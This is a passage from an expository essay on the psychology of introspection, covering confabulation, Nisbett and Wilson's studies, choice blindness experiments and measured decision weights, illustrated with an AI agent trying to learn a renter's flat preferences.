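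Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected them, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misheard or were talking to a madman. Nisbett and Wilson allow that some may have denied it only to avoid looking silly.

In another of their studies, people reversed cause and effect. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being rigid and distrustful of his students. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group denied that disliking him had affected these ratings, and said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

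Those students were probably wrong to deny the first effect, at least as a group. They may have been partly right about the second, because once a man's coldness has made his accent grate, the accent may well make people dislike him a little more. But the accent cannot explain why the two groups felt so differently about him, since both heard the same one.

The renter could easily make this mistake. If she was relieved by the low rent, the rooms may have looked brighter to her than they were. She would then remember a bright flat and sincerely give its brightness as her reason for taking it.

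### Influences that made no difference

Nisbett and Wilson also looked for the opposite mistake, in which people credit something that had no effect. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. Students found the extract no less moving without it, but 86 per cent of those who had read the passage said it had increased the emotional impact. In another study, students watched a documentary while someone ran a power saw in the hall. The noise did not detectably change their ratings of the film, but 55 per cent said it had lowered at least one rating.

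Students' reports were more accurate when the film was out of focus. The poor focus didn't affect their ratings either, and most of them correctly said so. Nisbett and Wilson describe this as the only reasonably accurate set of reports in their studies.

They also admit that they picked the situations largely "because we felt that subjects would be wrong." But they add that their own predictions were no more accurate than their participants' reports. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect had one.

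The second admission supports their theory, since it suggests that psychologists explain behaviour with much the same theories as everybody else and make much the same mistakes. But the sample is still biased, because the researchers tested influences they thought people would misjudge and left out ordinary cases, such as turning down a coat because it costs too much. Their studies show that these errors occur, but don't measure how often people are wrong about why they do things.

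### Do people know more than an onlooker?

If people explain their own judgments with shared theories, an onlooker with the same theories should explain those judgments just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file on someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Each woman judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, and then said how each detail had affected each judgment. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, only answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew the person was attractive.

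| Judgment | Correlation of women's reports with real effects | Correlation of women's reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The women were accurate only about intelligence, where most people know what is supposed to matter, and the observers were just as accurate there. The two groups gave similar answers in every case. Nisbett and Wilson proposed counting a correct report as a sign of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

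These figures are less decisive than they look. Each correlation compares five pairs of averages, one for each detail in the file. With so few points, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. The averages are also weak evidence about whether a particular woman knew what had affected her own judgment. And two people can reach the same answer in different ways. One may learn that it is raining by looking out of the window, and the other by hearing it on the radio.

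In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller argued that several of the studies by Nisbett and his associates had used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the data on the job applicant and found clear evidence that the women had access to their own mental processes. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes in a way that prevented people from knowing them. A woman who read about the spilled coffee never saw the file without it. To report the effect correctly, she would have had to know how she would have judged the applicant if the coffee had not been spilled.

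Smith and Miller's other main complaint was that nothing could disprove the theory, partly because Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes they said people can't report. One of their own anecdotes illustrates the problem. An acquaintance told them he knew how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, because he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They replied that the uncle's name was only an intermediate result, and that he still didn't know how he had come up with it. If whatever a person reports counts as a result, then the claim that people can't report processes is true by definition, and we learn nothing about people from it.

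A similar problem affects an earlier experiment of Nisbett's on electric shocks. Participants who took a dummy pill and were told it would cause palpitations and trembling accepted four times as much current as the others. The researchers thought these participants had blamed the pill for symptoms that the shocks were causing. Only 3 of 12 said afterwards that they had thought anything like this. Nisbett and Wilson took this as evidence that people are unaware of their own reasoning, but perhaps the other nine had not reasoned that way at all. Nisbett and Wilson reply that, whatever the participants were thinking, something about the pill made the difference, and hardly anyone mentioned it. That seems right, but it shows only that people missed a cause, not that they had reasoned without noticing.

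In 1980, the psychologist Peter White published what he presented as a refutation of Nisbett and Wilson. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed his data and found no support for his hypothesis that people explain themselves more accurately when they remember the events. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, 2006) describes the debate as having stalled in "multiple layers of inconclusiveness confusing just about everyone involved." Wilson wrote in 2002 that the original claims had gone too far.

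The claim that people explain their own choices no better than onlookers do has held up less well than the evidence that they make individual errors. In their 2014 critical review, *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks cite three studies from the 1980s in which people explained their own responses better than observers did. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* found the same in 2025, even when the observers were well informed.

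### The split brain

In all these experiments, the researchers had to infer what influenced people from differences between groups. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga could directly control what influenced his patients. To treat their severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of their brains. In most people the language areas are mainly in the left hemisphere, as *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, from the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), explains. Each hemisphere also receives what the person sees on the opposite side, and mostly controls the opposite hand. Gazzaniga could therefore show something to the right hemisphere alone, then ask the patient to explain what they had just done. The patient had to answer using the left hemisphere.

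In Michael Gazzaniga's best-known case, from the 1970s, he and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient called P.S. two pictures at once, a chicken's claw to the left hemisphere and a snowy scene to the right. They then asked P.S. to pick matching pictures from a set he could see in full. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked why, P.S. said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

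P.S. almost certainly chose the shovel because it went with the snow, but he could not say so because information about the snow had not reached the parts of his brain that he needed for speech. He could see that he was pointing to a shovel, and he found a reason that fitted what he knew. He did not seem to feel that he was guessing. Gazzaniga called whatever produces such explanations in the left hemisphere "the interpreter", and argued that it works the same way in healthy people. Carruthers cites patients like P.S. to support his theory of self-interpretation.

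The case of P.S. is the clearest example of confabulation in this literature because the experimenters knew what each hemisphere had seen. It shows that someone can explain an action fluently and sincerely without any access to its cause. Healthy people may not usually explain themselves this way, since their hemispheres are still connected. The evidence also comes from only a handful of patients, and P.S. was right that he chose the chicken because he had seen a claw.

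### Asking during a choice and asking afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson questioned people seconds or minutes after they had made a judgment. They accepted that people might do better if someone interrupted them during the judgment, or told them in advance to pay attention to their thoughts. Ericsson and Simon (1980) built a theory around this difference in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposing that people can reliably report what they are attending to at the time. If you ask someone to think aloud while she works on a problem, she only has to say what is already on her mind. If you ask her later, she has to retrieve it. If you ask about something she never attended to, she has nothing to retrieve and can only infer an answer.

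By this account, the students who said "Tide" explained their answer wrongly because they had not thought about the moon when they gave it, so they had to come up with a theory when asked why. Ericsson and Simon accept that people in such studies were no more accurate than onlookers, but deny that this discredits every kind of verbal report.

How someone asks the question also matters. Suppose a researcher asks people who have just solved a problem whether they did it by setting smaller goals along the way. A "yes" proves little, since they could say that without remembering anything. If they immediately describe particular goals that suit the problem and fit the other evidence of how they solved it, they are probably remembering. Likewise, the agent would learn more by asking the renter what she remembers noticing when she first walked into her current flat than by asking why she chose it.

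It could do better still by asking her to talk into her phone as she goes round the flats on Saturday. It should ask her only to say what she is thinking, not to justify herself, because Ericsson and Simon found that talking affects people's thinking only when the instructions make them attend to things they would otherwise have ignored. But thinking aloud records what a person attends to, not what determines her choice. If the renter has already crossed off every expensive flat before leaving the house, she may talk about windows all afternoon without mentioning rent.

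Her explanation is likely to become less reliable the longer she waits. Nisbett and Wilson expected people's accounts of themselves to become more stereotyped with time, as they forget what was there and fill the gaps with what usually would have been. People can also forget what they used to think. In a study by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, high-school students gave their opinions on busing pupils between districts to integrate schools. A week or two later, they discussed it in groups of three who had all been on the same side, joined by a fourth student to whom the researchers had given arguments for the other side.

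Most of those who had supported busing now opposed it. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answers, and warned them that they still had the forms to check. Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered well. Those who had supported busing before a discussion remembered, on average, having opposed it, and no student who took part in a discussion said it had changed their mind. This is a problem for the agent if it needs to know what the renter wanted two weeks ago. If a friend has since persuaded her to care about light, she may sincerely tell the agent that she always did.

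### From a missed cause to a mistaken reason

The stocking experiment directly shows that people did not know position had affected their choice. Many writers have taken it to show that people do not know their own reasons, but that conclusion requires assuming that position affected the choice without working through any reason the shopper had.

Newell and Shanks think this assumption is probably false. They say a fair test of awareness should ask about information relevant to the decision, ask as soon as possible, give people the same cues they had when deciding, and avoid pressures that affect only what they say. The question about position doesn't meet the first requirement. People in the study tended to look at the stockings from left to right. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with the one before and prefers the newer one if it is no worse. If the pairs are identical, she will choose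 the last. Position affected her choice by setting the order in which she looked, but she was judging quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the one she saw on Thursday, since nobody would say the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the stockings in this way. If all 52 had followed the rule exactly, they would all have chosen the rightmost pair, but some chose the leftmost. The rule also justifies saying only that the last pair was no worse than the others. A shopper who praised its superior weave had either seen a difference that wasn't there or made one up.

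Some shoppers may have been like Bortolotti's Sylvia, who sincerely believed her pair was the brightest. Others may have been like Roberto, who didn't know that position had influenced his choice. Still others may have seen no difference, taken the last pair because they had to name one, and thought of its quality only when the interviewer asked why. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the experiment's results. To do that, they would need to include a pair that was better and vary its position on the table. If shoppers chose that pair wherever it was and gave its quality as their reason, they would be right about their reason even if position still influenced them a little.

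The philosopher Louise Antony, commenting on Newell and Shanks, suggests that the design tends to encourage people to confabulate. The four pairs were identical, so the shoppers had no good reason to prefer any of them, and any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. She compares this to testing people's colour vision in very dim light. People might introspect reliably when they have a reason to find, and fall back on theories only when they don't. She admits that this would be hard to test, because the experimenter would have to know a person's real reason.

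That is a fair defence of introspection, but people in dim light usually know it is dark. The shoppers did not say they had no reason, and they seem to have felt no difference between finding a reason and inventing one. An agent reading the renter's message also has no way to tell whether the renter found the reason or invented it.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, makes two further objections to how people have read the stocking case. It argues first that researchers confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper may be able to introspect her deciding, for example by noticing that she is comparing two pairs and then settling on one, without knowing what made her settle on it. Second, it says researchers confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back. A shopper who is asked after choosing why she picked that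 pair may be reasoning or looking back when she answers, so a wrong answer is not evidence against introspection.

Both objections seem right, and they defend introspection against a charge that the experiment never tested. They do less to show that the renter is right about her reasons. When she says she chose her flat for its light, the agent needs to know whether the light made the difference, and she could be wrong about that even if she introspected perfectly as she decided.

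Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they review. Other psychologists thought this went too far. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that such evidence is only as good as its test of awareness, but think Newell and Shanks understate how much of it exists. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree that nobody has established an "intelligent" unconscious, but worry that careless readers will conclude that there are no unconscious influences at all. The word pairs support their caution. Comparing the stockings one after another can explain which stockings people chose, but it is hard to see what conscious rule would lead from "ocean-moon" to a brand of detergent.

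The reason a person gives may have influenced her choice even if she missed another cause. Refuting that reason requires showing that she would have chosen the same thing without it. Nisbett and Wilson came closest to this when they removed the passage about the crib or turned on the power saw, and found that the influence people reported made no difference. But the researchers had suggested those influences themselves, and they never ran the same check on reasons people volunteered. The agent therefore can't conclude from the low rent on the renter's old leases that she is wrong about light. To find out, it would need to see what she chose when the rents were the same and only the light differed.

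## Choice blindness, or giving reasons for a choice one did not make

To show that someone's reason for a choice is wrong, a researcher normally has to find out what caused the choice. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden found a way to show it without knowing the cause. They let people choose between two pictures, secretly gave them the one they had turned down, and asked why they had chosen it. If someone praises a feature that only the rejected picture has, that feature cannot be why they picked the one they chose.

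Johansson's team called the result "choice blindness", which suggests that people don't notice the swap. The experimenters could observe only that people didn't report it, and much of the later argument has been about whether some of them noticed it anyway.

### One trial

An experimenter shows a participant photographs of two women's faces and asks which is more attractive. The participant picks one, say a dark-haired woman. The experimenter appears to hand him that picture but uses a hidden second card to give him the other one, which shows a blonde, and asks why he chose her. If he says this is the wrong picture, the trial counts as detected at the time. If he gives no sign of having noticed until the interview at the end, it counts as detected afterwards.

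Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, describe the original experiment, which they later repeated. Each of 120 people judged 15 pairs and explained six of their choices, three of which were swaps. Participants objected to 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and the total rose to 26 per cent with those they detected afterwards. Someone who has caught one swap will be on guard for the next, so Johansson's team also calculated the rates without the trials that followed each person's first detection, which lowered them to about 8 and 20 per cent.

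People caught 36 per cent of the swaps when they could take as long as they liked to choose, and 20 per cent when they had two or five seconds. They caught no more when the two faces looked less alike. Of the people who reported no swaps, 84 per cent said, when asked, that they would have noticed one.

### Reasons that sound the same

In the 2005 experiment, independent raters judged how emotional, specific and certain each explanation was, without knowing which ones followed a swap. They found no difference between explanations of real choices and explanations given after a swap. A year later, Johansson and colleagues recorded 80 new participants and made a closer comparison, between 228 explanations of real choices and 163 that followed undetected swaps. Answers averaged 20 words when the experimenter simply asked for a reason, and 97 words when the experimenter nodded, smiled and asked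 for more.

The researchers used more than 30 measures, including counts of hedges such as "I think", pauses, laughter and pronouns. They found only two differences, both in the longer answers. People explaining real choices used slightly more nouns (8.9 per 100 words, against 7.8) and slightly more positive adjectives (4.7 against 3.7) than people explaining choices they had not made. With so many measures, two differences of this size could easily have arisen by chance, and neither appeared in the explanations from 2005. The word counts did find more than 20 differences between men and women, so they were sensitive enough to detect some differences.

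Some explanations plainly fitted the face the person had rejected. One person said "I chose her because I love blondes" after choosing a dark-haired woman. Another justified the swapped face by saying that "the other one had a more pointy chin", a complaint about the face he or she had preferred. Other explanations are harder to classify. Someone who picked a face for its big eyes, and then received another big-eyed face, could truthfully give the same reason for both. Johansson and colleagues think this cannot explain most of their results, because the reasons often matched the swapped face so well.

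### Jam, morals and votes

The psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard raised two doubts in a commentary on the 2006 paper. Few people care much which of two strangers is more attractive, so it may be easier to invent a reason than to accept that the choice has gone wrong. They also suspected that some participants noticed the swap but didn't like to tell the experimenter.

Johansson's team answered the first doubt with an experiment in a supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and said which they preferred. The researchers secretly switched the contents of the containers, then asked the shoppers to try their favourite again and explain why they liked it. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed at most a fifth of the switches at the time.

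Moore and Haggard had suggested that a moral decision would be a better test. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg ran such a test, using a survey form that secretly reversed some of people's answers to moral questions. People again defended the opposite of the positions they had just taken. In 2013 Hall and colleagues reported that altering people's answers to a political survey in Sweden could also change how they intended to vote, and in 2018 Strandberg and colleagues reported lasting changes in political attitudes. By 2026 researchers had also tried the swap on AI responses.

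The effect on votes did not appear in Argentina. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) adapted the Swedish study for the country's 2015 presidential election. Three magicians posing as researchers stopped 56 people in Buenos Aires and asked how far they agreed with 12 political statements. While each person filled in the form, the magician prepared another with some of the answers reversed, and then switched the two. People caught 40 per cent of the altered answers that the magician asked them to justify, and assumed the mistake was their own. The magician then added up the answers, which appeared to show that the person favoured the other candidate. Nobody changed their vote. Some said the questions hadn't touched on what they really believed.

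People caught the change more often when their opinions were stronger, from about 14 per cent of the time for the weakest opinions to 40 per cent for the strongest. In an online version, 3,106 people asked to change 45 per cent of the altered answers, but only about 7 per cent of the unaltered ones. Voting intentions again barely changed.

People who let an altered answer stand were still a little less confident in it, rating their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 80 for unaltered answers of similar strength. Rieznik and colleagues attribute this to a mechanism that monitors people's thoughts without their awareness. A simpler explanation may be that some people half noticed the change and didn't bother to correct it.

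The Argentine results suggest that getting people to defend a mark on a questionnaire is easier than changing what they plan to do. If the AI agent wrongly records that the renter wants a balcony, she may well explain why balconies matter to her. The agent would have much more trouble convincing her that she had decided to move to another city.

### Liking the option one has defended

People who defend an option they turned down may come to like it more. Johansson and colleagues (2014) reported that people rated a face more highly after a swap had led them to believe they had chosen it. In that study, people rated both faces right after each trial, always starting with the one they had supposedly chosen. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, argued that people could have saved effort by giving the first face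 the higher rating, and that this rating could then have influenced any later one.

Taya and colleagues therefore collected the ratings in a separate task about six minutes later, with the faces in random order. Their 32 participants, in Singapore, judged 20 pairs and explained ten of their choices. In five of those ten, the researchers had swapped the faces, and participants objected to 17 per cent of the swaps. The researchers calculated how much more attractive people found the face they had originally chosen than the one they had rejected. The table gives the results, on a standardised scale, for the 25 people who rated the faces again about two weeks later.

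| Type of trial | Lead of the original choice on the day | Lead about two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Chose, without explaining | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Chose, then explained the real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Chose, then explained the swapped face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Explaining a real choice seems to have strengthened people's preference for the face they had chosen, and explaining a swapped face as if they had chosen it weakened that preference. Even then, people on average still preferred their original choice. Two weeks later, whether the faces had been swapped made no detectable difference.

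Taya and colleagues can't tell whether defending the face caused the change, because everyone in their study who saw a swapped face also had to explain choosing it. Believing that they had chosen it may have been enough. In either case, if preferences for flats change as preferences for faces did, an agent that misremembers which flat the renter liked could briefly shift her preference towards the wrong one. This would matter most if she had to decide that afternoon.

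### People who noticed and said nothing

Moore and Haggard also suspected that people might notice the swap and keep quiet. Johansson's team replied that many of the nearly 500 people they had tested were utterly surprised when told about the swaps. They also pointed to the 84 per cent who said they would have noticed a swap. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who had noticed and kept quiet could truthfully say the same.

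Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested the doubt more directly. In their first experiment, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs and picked the one in each pair that they thought had scored higher for beauty in a photography competition. On eight trials, the computer then displayed the rejected photograph for five seconds as if they had picked it, while an eye tracker measured their pupils. An experimenter in the room asked them to explain each of these choices. Afterwards, the researchers told them that some photographs had been swapped and asked them to find the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all 30.

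In the second experiment, 23 people did much the same with black-and-white photographs of women's faces, choosing the more attractive one.

| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps people reported at the time | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Swaps people identified afterwards | 84.5% | 43.5% |
| Share of unreported swaps they identified afterwards | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Share of reported swaps they identified afterwards | 86.5% | 52.7% |
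| Unswapped pairs they wrongly marked as swaps | 3.3% | 8.7% |

Ten people in the first experiment never objected to a swap. Afterwards they identified 6.7 of the eight swaps on average, about as many as everyone else. Nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. The first two swaps visibly surprised one participant, who said things like "Huh? I did not choose that" and then gave reasons for the pictures anyway. Participants who objected to only some swaps often thought at first that they had pressed the wrong key or that the program had gone wrong.

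Identifying a swap afterwards doesn't prove that someone noticed it at the time. Once a person knows there were swaps, she can look at a pair, think "I would never have picked that one, but I remember talking about it," and work out that it was a swap, even if she suspected nothing when she saw it. Grassi and colleagues accept that such reasoning may have affected their results. But 30 of the 41 people mentioned the changes when the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything special, before they were told about the swaps. So most people must have noticed at least some swaps during the experiment, even if 84.5 per cent overestimates how many.

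With faces, the memory test probably misses some swaps that people noticed silently, since they later identified only about half of the swaps they had objected to out loud. If they remembered silent and spoken detections equally well, then after allowing for wrong guesses, they noticed about half of the swaps they did not report. This rough estimate suggests that with faces, both silent detection and failure to notice are common.

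The researchers measured pupils because pupils widen when people are surprised. In both experiments, people's pupils widened more after swaps than after real choices, and by about as much whether or not they objected. This fits the idea that people who didn't object had still noticed. However, in the experiment with faces, pupils also widened after swaps that people neither reported nor identified afterwards. Perhaps people noticed those swaps and forgot them, or perhaps pupils can respond to a swap that the person isn't aware of, in which case wider pupils don't show that anyone noticed. An earlier eye-tracking study also found wider pupils after unreported swaps, but its authors thought the widening might reflect mental effort.

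It is hard to say how far this applies to the original experiment. Someone looking at a screen can easily suspect a mistyped key or a faulty program, but someone who has just watched an experimenter hand him a card has good reason to think it's the one he picked. Grassi and colleagues also used eight swaps where Johansson's team had used three, and people objected more to later swaps. Only 10 of the 41 objected to the first one, although 31 identified it afterwards. The experiments show that people who don't object to a swap may still have noticed it, so silence is poor evidence of blindness, but they don't show how many of the silent people in 2005 had noticed.

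Even so, eight of the ten people who never objected said that they had given reasons for choosing the swapped picture. Grassi and colleagues call these reasons confabulated, but confabulators believe what they say, and these people seem to have known that the picture was not their choice and to have played along. They are closest to Swati, the shopper who takes "why?" as a request to justify her choice, except that they were justifying a choice they had not made. A principal might do the same if an agent's question sounds like a formality. If the agent asks, "What did you like about the flat on Mill Road?", she may say something pleasant about it and not mention that she never liked it.

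### Helping people remember

Petitmengin and colleagues suspected that people could remember their choices but were not trying to. They repeated the experiment with 30 management and engineering students, using the same faces as the 2006 study. Two of the three swaps followed the usual procedure. For the third, the interviewer gave the student the card face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping them relive the choice.

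The interviewer asked the student to imagine hearing the original question again and seeing the two faces where they had been. The interviewer then asked what the student had looked at first, what happened next, and how the student knew they had decided. The interviewer never asked why the student had chosen the face, because that question tends to prompt justifications. At the end, the student turned over the card.

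After these interviews, students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80 per cent), compared with 16 of 48 (33 per cent) under the usual procedure. These totals include swaps they recognised only later, sometimes after the researchers had explained the trick. Students objected immediately to 8 of 25 swaps with the interview and 5 of 48 without it.

This is a large improvement, especially since the students had to remember the face for half an hour instead of a few seconds. Part of it may have other causes, because the interviewer knew which cards were swaps, and a student who has just spent half an hour answering questions about a picture will probably look at it closely. The researchers say they checked that the interviewer gave no hints about the faces, but an expectant look would not appear in a transcript. Still, many students probably had a usable memory of the face that the usual question did not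 prompt them to consult.

Petitmengin and colleagues also conclude that the students reliably described how they had chosen. Some students said they had compared the faces feature by feature, mentally laying one over the other like tracing paper. Others said they had imagined meeting each woman and noticed how they felt. Catching the swap doesn't show that these accounts are accurate, though they may be. To catch it, a student only needs to remember the chosen face, and could do so while being wrong about whether the smile or the hair had decided the choice.

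Politeness cannot explain every failure either. In *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, a doctoral thesis that Johansson and Hall supervised, Vogel (2024) found that people still missed false feedback about their choices when told to look for it. They had no reason to keep quiet about swaps they spotted, so at least some of these must be real failures to notice.

Vogel also found the opposite mistake, in which people sometimes rejected the outcome they wanted because they thought they had made the wrong movement to get it. So people seem to judge whether a picture is the one they chose by what they think their hand did as well as by which picture they liked. Carruthers would expect this, since he thinks people infer their own decisions from such cues.

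Brain scans in the same thesis showed that people explaining choices they hadn't made used a network of brain areas that they also use to understand other people. Vogel takes this as support for the view that introspection is a kind of self-interpretation. But people can do little except interpret when they explain a choice they never made, so this finding doesn't settle how they explain the choices they did make.

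### Are the real reasons invented too?

Johansson's team wrote that people may sometimes confabulate about some kinds of decision. They treated a much bolder claim, that people also invent the reasons they give for their real choices, as a hypothesis for further experiments. Choice blindness can seem to support the bolder claim because the reasons people invent for choices they didn't make look just like the ones they give for their real choices.

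Explanations with very different origins can look alike. Software that tries to separate lies from true statements by their wording is right only about 60 to 65 per cent of the time, and untrained people do no better than chance. Even liars, who know they are making things up, leave few traces in their wording, so we should not expect many more from people who sincerely believe the explanations they make up.

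The explanations of swaps also come from people in quite different situations:

- Some have forgotten which face they chose. They see a face that they believe they picked and say what is good about it.
- Others know that it is the wrong face but are too polite to say so, or think that they are supposed to play along.
- Some don't much mind which face they get. One of Grassi's participants called a choice "a 50:50 decision", and people reported fewer swaps when they had been less confident. Someone like this may have changed his mind on seeing the face again, and his reasons for liking it now may be perfectly good.
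- Others remember which face they chose but don't know what attracted them to it.

People in the last group would catch the swap. The rate at which people detect swaps therefore doesn't measure how well they know their reasons. A shopper in Nisbett and Wilson's study would surely have noticed if the interviewer had handed her a nightgown instead of the stockings she chose, but she still wouldn't have known that position had affected her choice. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people are less "introspectively blind" than earlier studies suggested, but their evidence is about whether people know what they chose and is little help in judging whether they know why.

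An undetected swap is sometimes evidence about whether a person knows his reasons. If a man chose a photo of a woman for her dark hair and still has that reason in mind, he should object when the experimenter hands him a photo of a blonde woman. If he sincerely accepts it, he has either forgotten his reason or never knew it. The experiment can't show which, and forgetting why one preferred a stranger's face for four seconds is at most a minor failure of self-knowledge.

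Petitmengin and colleagues suggest that people who have to explain a choice with the picture in front of them usually just describe the picture, whether or not it is the one they chose. This would plausibly explain why the two sets of explanations look alike. If so, the bold claim is partly right, because people are not remembering their reasons even when they explain a real choice. But what they say may still be true. A man who liked a woman's smile enough to choose her will probably like it when he looks again, and he will be right if he gives it as his reason, though by Bortolotti's definition his explanation could still be confabulation.

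If an agent shows the renter photographs of a flat and asks why she liked it, she may just describe the photographs. Her answer will then sound equally convincing even if the agent has the wrong flat, so it can't confirm the agent's records. The agent would do better to ask what she remembers before showing her the photographs.

Even then, she could remember the right flat and give the wrong reason for liking it. Checking her reason would require looking at many of her choices, because almost any two flats differ in a dozen ways.

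## How accurately people report what they weighed

The agent could show the renter 100 pairs of invented flats and ask which of each pair she would take. From her answers it could work out her decision weights, which are how much rent, size and light each count in her choices. It could then ask what weights she thinks she used. Psychologists have been comparing calculated weights with reported ones since around 1970, and how closely the weights match is the nearest thing they have to a score for how well people know their own reasons.

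### From choices to weights

The simplest version assumes that a person adds up the merits of each flat. Every attribute gets a score from 0 for the worst on offer to 1 for the best, so a high score for rent means a low rent. The value of a flat is the sum of each score x multiplied by its weight w:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Nobody is perfectly consistent, so a second rule turns the difference in value between two flats into the probability of choosing flat A:

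P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

β measures how closely her choices follow value. If it is zero, she is equally likely to take either flat, and if it is very large, she almost always takes the one with the higher value. A computer then tries many sets of weights and keeps the set that makes her actual choices most probable.

Suppose this gives the renter weights of 0.7 for rent, 0.2 for size and 0.1 for light. When the agent asks, she reports 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Flat A is cheap and dark, and flat B is expensive and bright.

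| | Rent | Size | Light | Value by fitted weights | Value by reported weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Flat B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

The first value is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.75, and the others are calculated the same way. A has the higher value under the fitted weights, and B has the higher value under the reported weights. If β is 5, the model gives her about an 80 per cent chance of taking A, but someone who used the weights she reported would have only a 40 per cent chance of taking it.

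Her mistake matters only for some pairs. If one of two equally large flats is both cheaper and brighter, both sets of weights rank it first. If one is cheaper and the other brighter, the two sets rank the flats differently only when the gap in light is between one and seven times the gap in rent. For A and B it is 1.4 times. An agent relying on her reported weights could predict her choices correctly for weeks before it came across a pair like this.

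Researchers usually score the match by correlating the two sets of weights. A correlation of 1 means that the reported weights rise and fall exactly with the fitted ones, and 0 means they are unrelated. The renter scores 0.36, though a correlation over three attributes is very rough. The correlation can also be high when the reported weights are somewhat off. If she had reported 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, she would have scored 0.98, but using those weights would still lead to the wrong flat in some close cases. Some researchers therefore also count how many choices would have been different under the reported weights.

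A weight also depends on how much the available options differ. Her weights of 0.7 and 0.1 mean that going from the most expensive flat on the list to the cheapest matters seven times as much to her as going from the darkest to the brightest. If all the rents were within £20 of each other, her fitted weight for rent would be tiny, however careful she is with money. If she answers the agent's question by thinking about rent in general, her number may not match the fitted weight even though she knows herself well.

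### Early studies, and what they assumed

Much of the early work studied experts. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, note that investment analysts had long wanted to understand how acknowledged experts reach their decisions. In the usual design, described in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024), people made a long series of judgments, often more than 100, and then said how heavily they had weighted each piece of information. The researchers compared these reports with weights from a linear regression, a standard way of fitting a weighted sum.

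People often misjudged how much weight they gave each factor. In a 1971 review, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported that people typically overestimated the weight they gave to minor factors and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones. The renter makes the same mistake when she reports 0.3 too little weight on rent and 0.3 too much on light. Later studies had mixed results.

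In 2025 Adam Morris, Ryan Carlson, Hedy Kober and M. J. Crockett objected, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, that the studies of the 1970s and 1980s assumed everybody weighs all the attributes and adds up the results. When they fitted several methods of choosing to people's choices, only 40 per cent of people turned out to choose that way. The rest used one or more of these shortcuts:

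- They chose by a single attribute, for example by always taking the cheapest home.
- They decided which attributes mattered and gave all of those equal weight.
- They noted which option was better on each attribute but ignored by how much.

If she uses the third shortcut, a researcher's wrong assumption can make her accurate report look mistaken. For example, two flats are the same size, but the first scores 0.55 on rent and 0.1 on light, and the second scores 0.5 on rent and 0.9 on light. She gives rent a weight of 0.7 and light a weight of 0.1. If she considers how much the flats differ on each attribute, the second wins narrowly. If she notes only which flat is better on each, the first wins by 0.7 to 0.1. A researcher who assumes that she considers how much they differ will conclude that she cares about rent even more than she does, and may then judge her correct report to be inaccurate.

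In an early study, *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks based on 11 factors. Both often let the importance of one factor depend on another, which a plain weighted sum cannot represent.

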